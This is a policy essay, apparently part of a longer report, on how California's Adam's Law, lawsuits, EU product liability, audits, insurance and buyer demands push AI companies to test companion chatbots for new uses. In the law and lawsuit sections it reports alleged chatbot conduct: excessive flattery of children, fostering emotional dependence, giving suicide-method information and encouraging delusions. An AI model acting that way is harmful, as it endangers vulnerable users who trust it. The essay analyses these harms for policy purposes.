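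On 10 September 2026, California adopted a stricter law for children, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, a company must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and document how it will reduce them, before offering it to children. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

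A duty triggered by a product change would miss a new use that grows while the product stays the same. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the risk assessments as annual, which would help a company notice such a use. Lawmakers have concentrated on children, for whom the evidence and public support were strongest, and older people have no equivalent protection. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies test their models with a typical adult in mind, and that people over 65 often combine declining judgement about AI with full control of their money and medical care.

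### The cost to users

Safety rules can also keep people from products that would help them. By default, Adam's Law limits children to two hours a day with a companion chatbot. A company must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child, so an adult who declines to prove their age may face the same limit. Business groups complained in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that a draft of the bill would impose new duties for adult users too.

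California also imposed a four-year ban on the sale of toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16. The ban prevents cases like Kumma, the teddy bear that discussed matches and sex, but it also blocks toys that have passed every sensible test. The ban is easier to defend if someone uses the four years to develop such tests.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025 because he feared it would in effect bar minors from using chatbots at all (Austin, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks*).

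OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The bill built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed and later paused, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A company loses less by taking precautions if its rivals must take them too, and it may also prefer rules that it already meets.

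### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

A court can hold a company responsible for harm even without a rule about companionship. In the United States, a company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if its competitors are equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court compared the low cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. The court's test is close to the condition for worthwhile safety work, *e × H > F*, and it applies to both planned and unplanned uses.

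The table summarises the main suits. The second column contains allegations, which the plaintiffs would have to prove.

| Suit | Allegation | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI, from October 2024 | Companion characters made children dependent and responded badly to suicidal thoughts | Argued that chatbot output is protected speech |
| The Raine family against OpenAI, August 2025 | ChatGPT provided information about suicide methods that Adam used | Denied responsibility, citing misuse and unintended use |
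| Eight US states against OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not | Points to its protections for different ages and offers to work with states |
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | The July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards | Had called the attack a "warning shot" and tightened its controls |

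The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). California's suit is unusual because it concerns an internal evaluation, which involved no customers.

OpenAI's response to the Raine family raises the central legal question about new uses, which is whether "unintended use" works as a defence. If it does, a company has less reason to study what people do with its product. The defence is weaker when the company's own records show that the use is common.

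In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the first claims against Character.AI proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. Character.AI and several families agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was responsible.

Character.AI made the clearest change in conduct associated with the suits. In November 2025, it stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It protected teenagers by excluding them, much as OpenAI had once dealt with Replika by ending their relationship. Teenagers who had found the conversations helpful lost them, and the change did not protect vulnerable adults.

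The effect of the Raine family's lawsuit on OpenAI is harder to isolate. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the family sued, and its scores on emotional reliance and mental health rose sharply between August and October 2025. But its head of safety systems had presented work on vulnerable users in June, before the suit, so the case may have sped up work already under way.

### How much of the harm liability reaches

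In the example of the new use, the company bears a tenth of the harm and would have to bear more than half for the safety work to be profitable. If courts award damages equal to the harm, the company would have to pay damages for more than 40% of the harm. If it pays damages for only 10% of the harm, those damages would have to be more than four times that harm.

People harmed by a chatbot are most likely to win compensation when there is a clear record of what it said and an obvious loss. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. A person who has gradually withdrawn from friends while using a chatbot has no comparable proof of harm.

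SB 243 lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation, which helps those whose losses are small or hard to measure, but they must still show that a violation injured them. Under Adam's Law, families can sue only for actual harm and only over certain duties, which do not include the risk assessment.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, victims do not have to prove that a company was careless, only that its product was defective and caused the damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including in ways the company never advertised. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses.

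A separate EU proposal on AI liability would have covered fault-based claims, but the Commission abandoned it in early 2025. The product directive gives no remedy to someone whose harm does not amount to a recognised condition.

### When testing creates a legal risk

Liability can also discourage testing, because a company that records a danger and does nothing looks worse in court than one that never knew. Suppose there is an even chance that a new use causes $20 million of harm. A $0.2 million test would reveal whether it does, and a $5 million repair would halve the harm. The table compares the company's average costs under two legal rules. Under the first, the company pays for 60% of the harm if it knew of the danger and did nothing, and for 10% otherwise. Under the second, it always pays for 60%.

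| Company's choice | Pays more only if it knew | Pays the same either way |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $1.0m | $6.0m |
| Test, and repair any problem | $3.2m | $5.7m |

The company saves $2.2 million by not testing under the first rule, but testing is slightly cheaper for it under the second. Testing reduces the average total cost to society from $10 million to $7.7 million.

The EU directive is closer to the second rule. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made a defect impossible to discover, but not because it failed to look. A legal duty to test, as in Adam's Law, also removes the advantage of ignorance, if someone checks the quality of the test. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, when the industry formally complied with the rules while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of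 uncomfortable knowledge.

### Incident reports and usage records

A company may learn of a new danger only when an outsider reports it. Williams and Scurrell cite a count of AI incidents that rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these numbers far too low, partly because laws such as SB 53 require reports only of very serious events. The increase is hard to interpret because more people used AI each year and reporters paid more attention.

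Adam's Law should make it easier for the public to report harm from chatbots. Companies must let third parties, such as a parent or doctor, report a danger to a child directly to the company. These people may notice harm that a satisfied user would never mention. The state's attorney general must also set up a public complaint system by 2028. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with a chatbot, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years.

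Independent researchers have gained less. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The official digest of the final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), does not mention one, and it states that audit reports sent to the attorney general are confidential. This protects children and trade secrets, but it also prevents researchers from comparing companies or noticing a use the auditor missed.

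Regulators can demand evidence that companies keep private. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and monitor their effects on children. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An inquiry forces a company to establish what it knows, though it does not mean that regulators have found wrongdoing.

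The EU's AI Office has similar powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. It can inspect company data, question staff and order companies to keep records. But it may use these powers only to check compliance with the AI Act, so they are little help with uses for which the Act sets no duties.

### What auditors would examine

An auditor usually checks a company against a standard, and is therefore unlikely to check a use that the standard leaves out. Current schemes differ in how far they avoid this.

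| Scheme | Status | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Required, with the first audits due by 2029 | Compliance with the rules on child safety |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary audits by registered auditors | Compliance with state law |
| White House accord | A voluntary promise by six companies | Depends on standards still to come |
| EU AI Office | At the Office's choice | Compliance with the AI Act |

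California does not generally require AI companies to hire an auditor, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can help reduce liability. This gives companies a reason to pay for an audit, and perhaps to prefer a narrow one. Since these audits measure compliance with state law, they would cover children's use of AI companions once Adam's Law applies. They would cover a safeguard that fails in Khmer or an adult's growing dependence on a chatbot only if another state law did.

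Another gap in Adam's Law is that, until 2032, companies with yearly revenue below $500 million don't have to submit or publish audit summaries. This saves small firms some expense, but many companion services are small, and they did much worse than general assistants in the study by Brewster and colleagues.

In September 2026, President Trump announced an accord under which technology leaders would "self-police", as CBS News reported in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies must choose their auditors before the standards exist. The standards could require companies to search their usage records for new uses. If the standards cover only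 controls for known dangers, the auditors will have little reason to search for new uses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or help with self-harm. Auditors would choose their own measures, and their conclusions would lapse when important assumptions stopped being true, for example because people had begun to use the system differently.

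That last condition suits new uses best, but somebody has to monitor use continuously to know when it applies. Auditors would also need to see private records and remain independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend trying other ways to pay auditors, as well as legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. Such protection makes outside tests easier to carry out, and nobody has to predict which uses need them.

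### Insurance without loss data

Insurance against claims gives a company less reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by charging careful clients less, requiring tests or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

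Trout considers insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, and much less so for small risks and harm to a product's own customers, where market pressure already encourages care. That pressure is weak when customers cannot recognise the harm. But insurance does not solve the problem, because an insurer pays only what its client would owe. If the client is liable for a tenth of the harm, the insurer's financial incentive to prevent it is also based on only that tenth.

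Compulsory insurance could do more where a firm is too poor to pay damages in full. A companion service with $5 million in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $50 million judgment. If the law required $50 million of cover, an insurer would have reason to care about the whole amount and could insist on tests before selling a policy.

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often claims occur. Suppose 20 firms have each offered a new kind of AI companion for a year without a claim. The true chance of a claim could still be as high as 14% a year. If a claim costs $10 million, the average yearly loss per firm could be anything from almost nothing to $1.4 million. After 1,000 firm-years without a claim, the upper limit would be about $30,000.

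Safety tests could partly replace the missing data, but an insurer would need evidence that firms with good results cause less harm. Car insurers could fund useful crash tests because they already had records of which crashes injured people. For a new use of AI, an insurer may find it easier to exclude the use from the policy. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked regulators to rule on AI exclusions, and they urge governments to decide quickly. A rich company still has a strong reason to be careful under an exclusion, since it must pay any damages itself, but it no longer has an insurer that might have demanded tests.

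Insurers can also encourage the wrong kind of care. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers had underpriced risks to win business, or had encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout proposes requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together, which would pool their knowledge of extreme risks. The proposal deliberately excludes the routine harm that most new uses cause.

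### Demands from buyers

A large buyer can demand tests before it signs a contract, without waiting for a law or insurance claims data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy advanced AI, especially for health and defence. Such requirements protect the uses the buyer is paying for. A hospital will ask about medical errors, but nobody negotiates on behalf of people who use a free chatbot for emotional support.

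When a school system requires an AI company to test long conversations with distressed teenagers, users outside the school system can also benefit. If the company responds by retraining its model, the consumer version may improve at little extra cost, but if it instead writes better standing instructions for the school version, other users gain nothing. A government that buys AI for schools could therefore also ask for results from the same tests on the version that pupils use at home.
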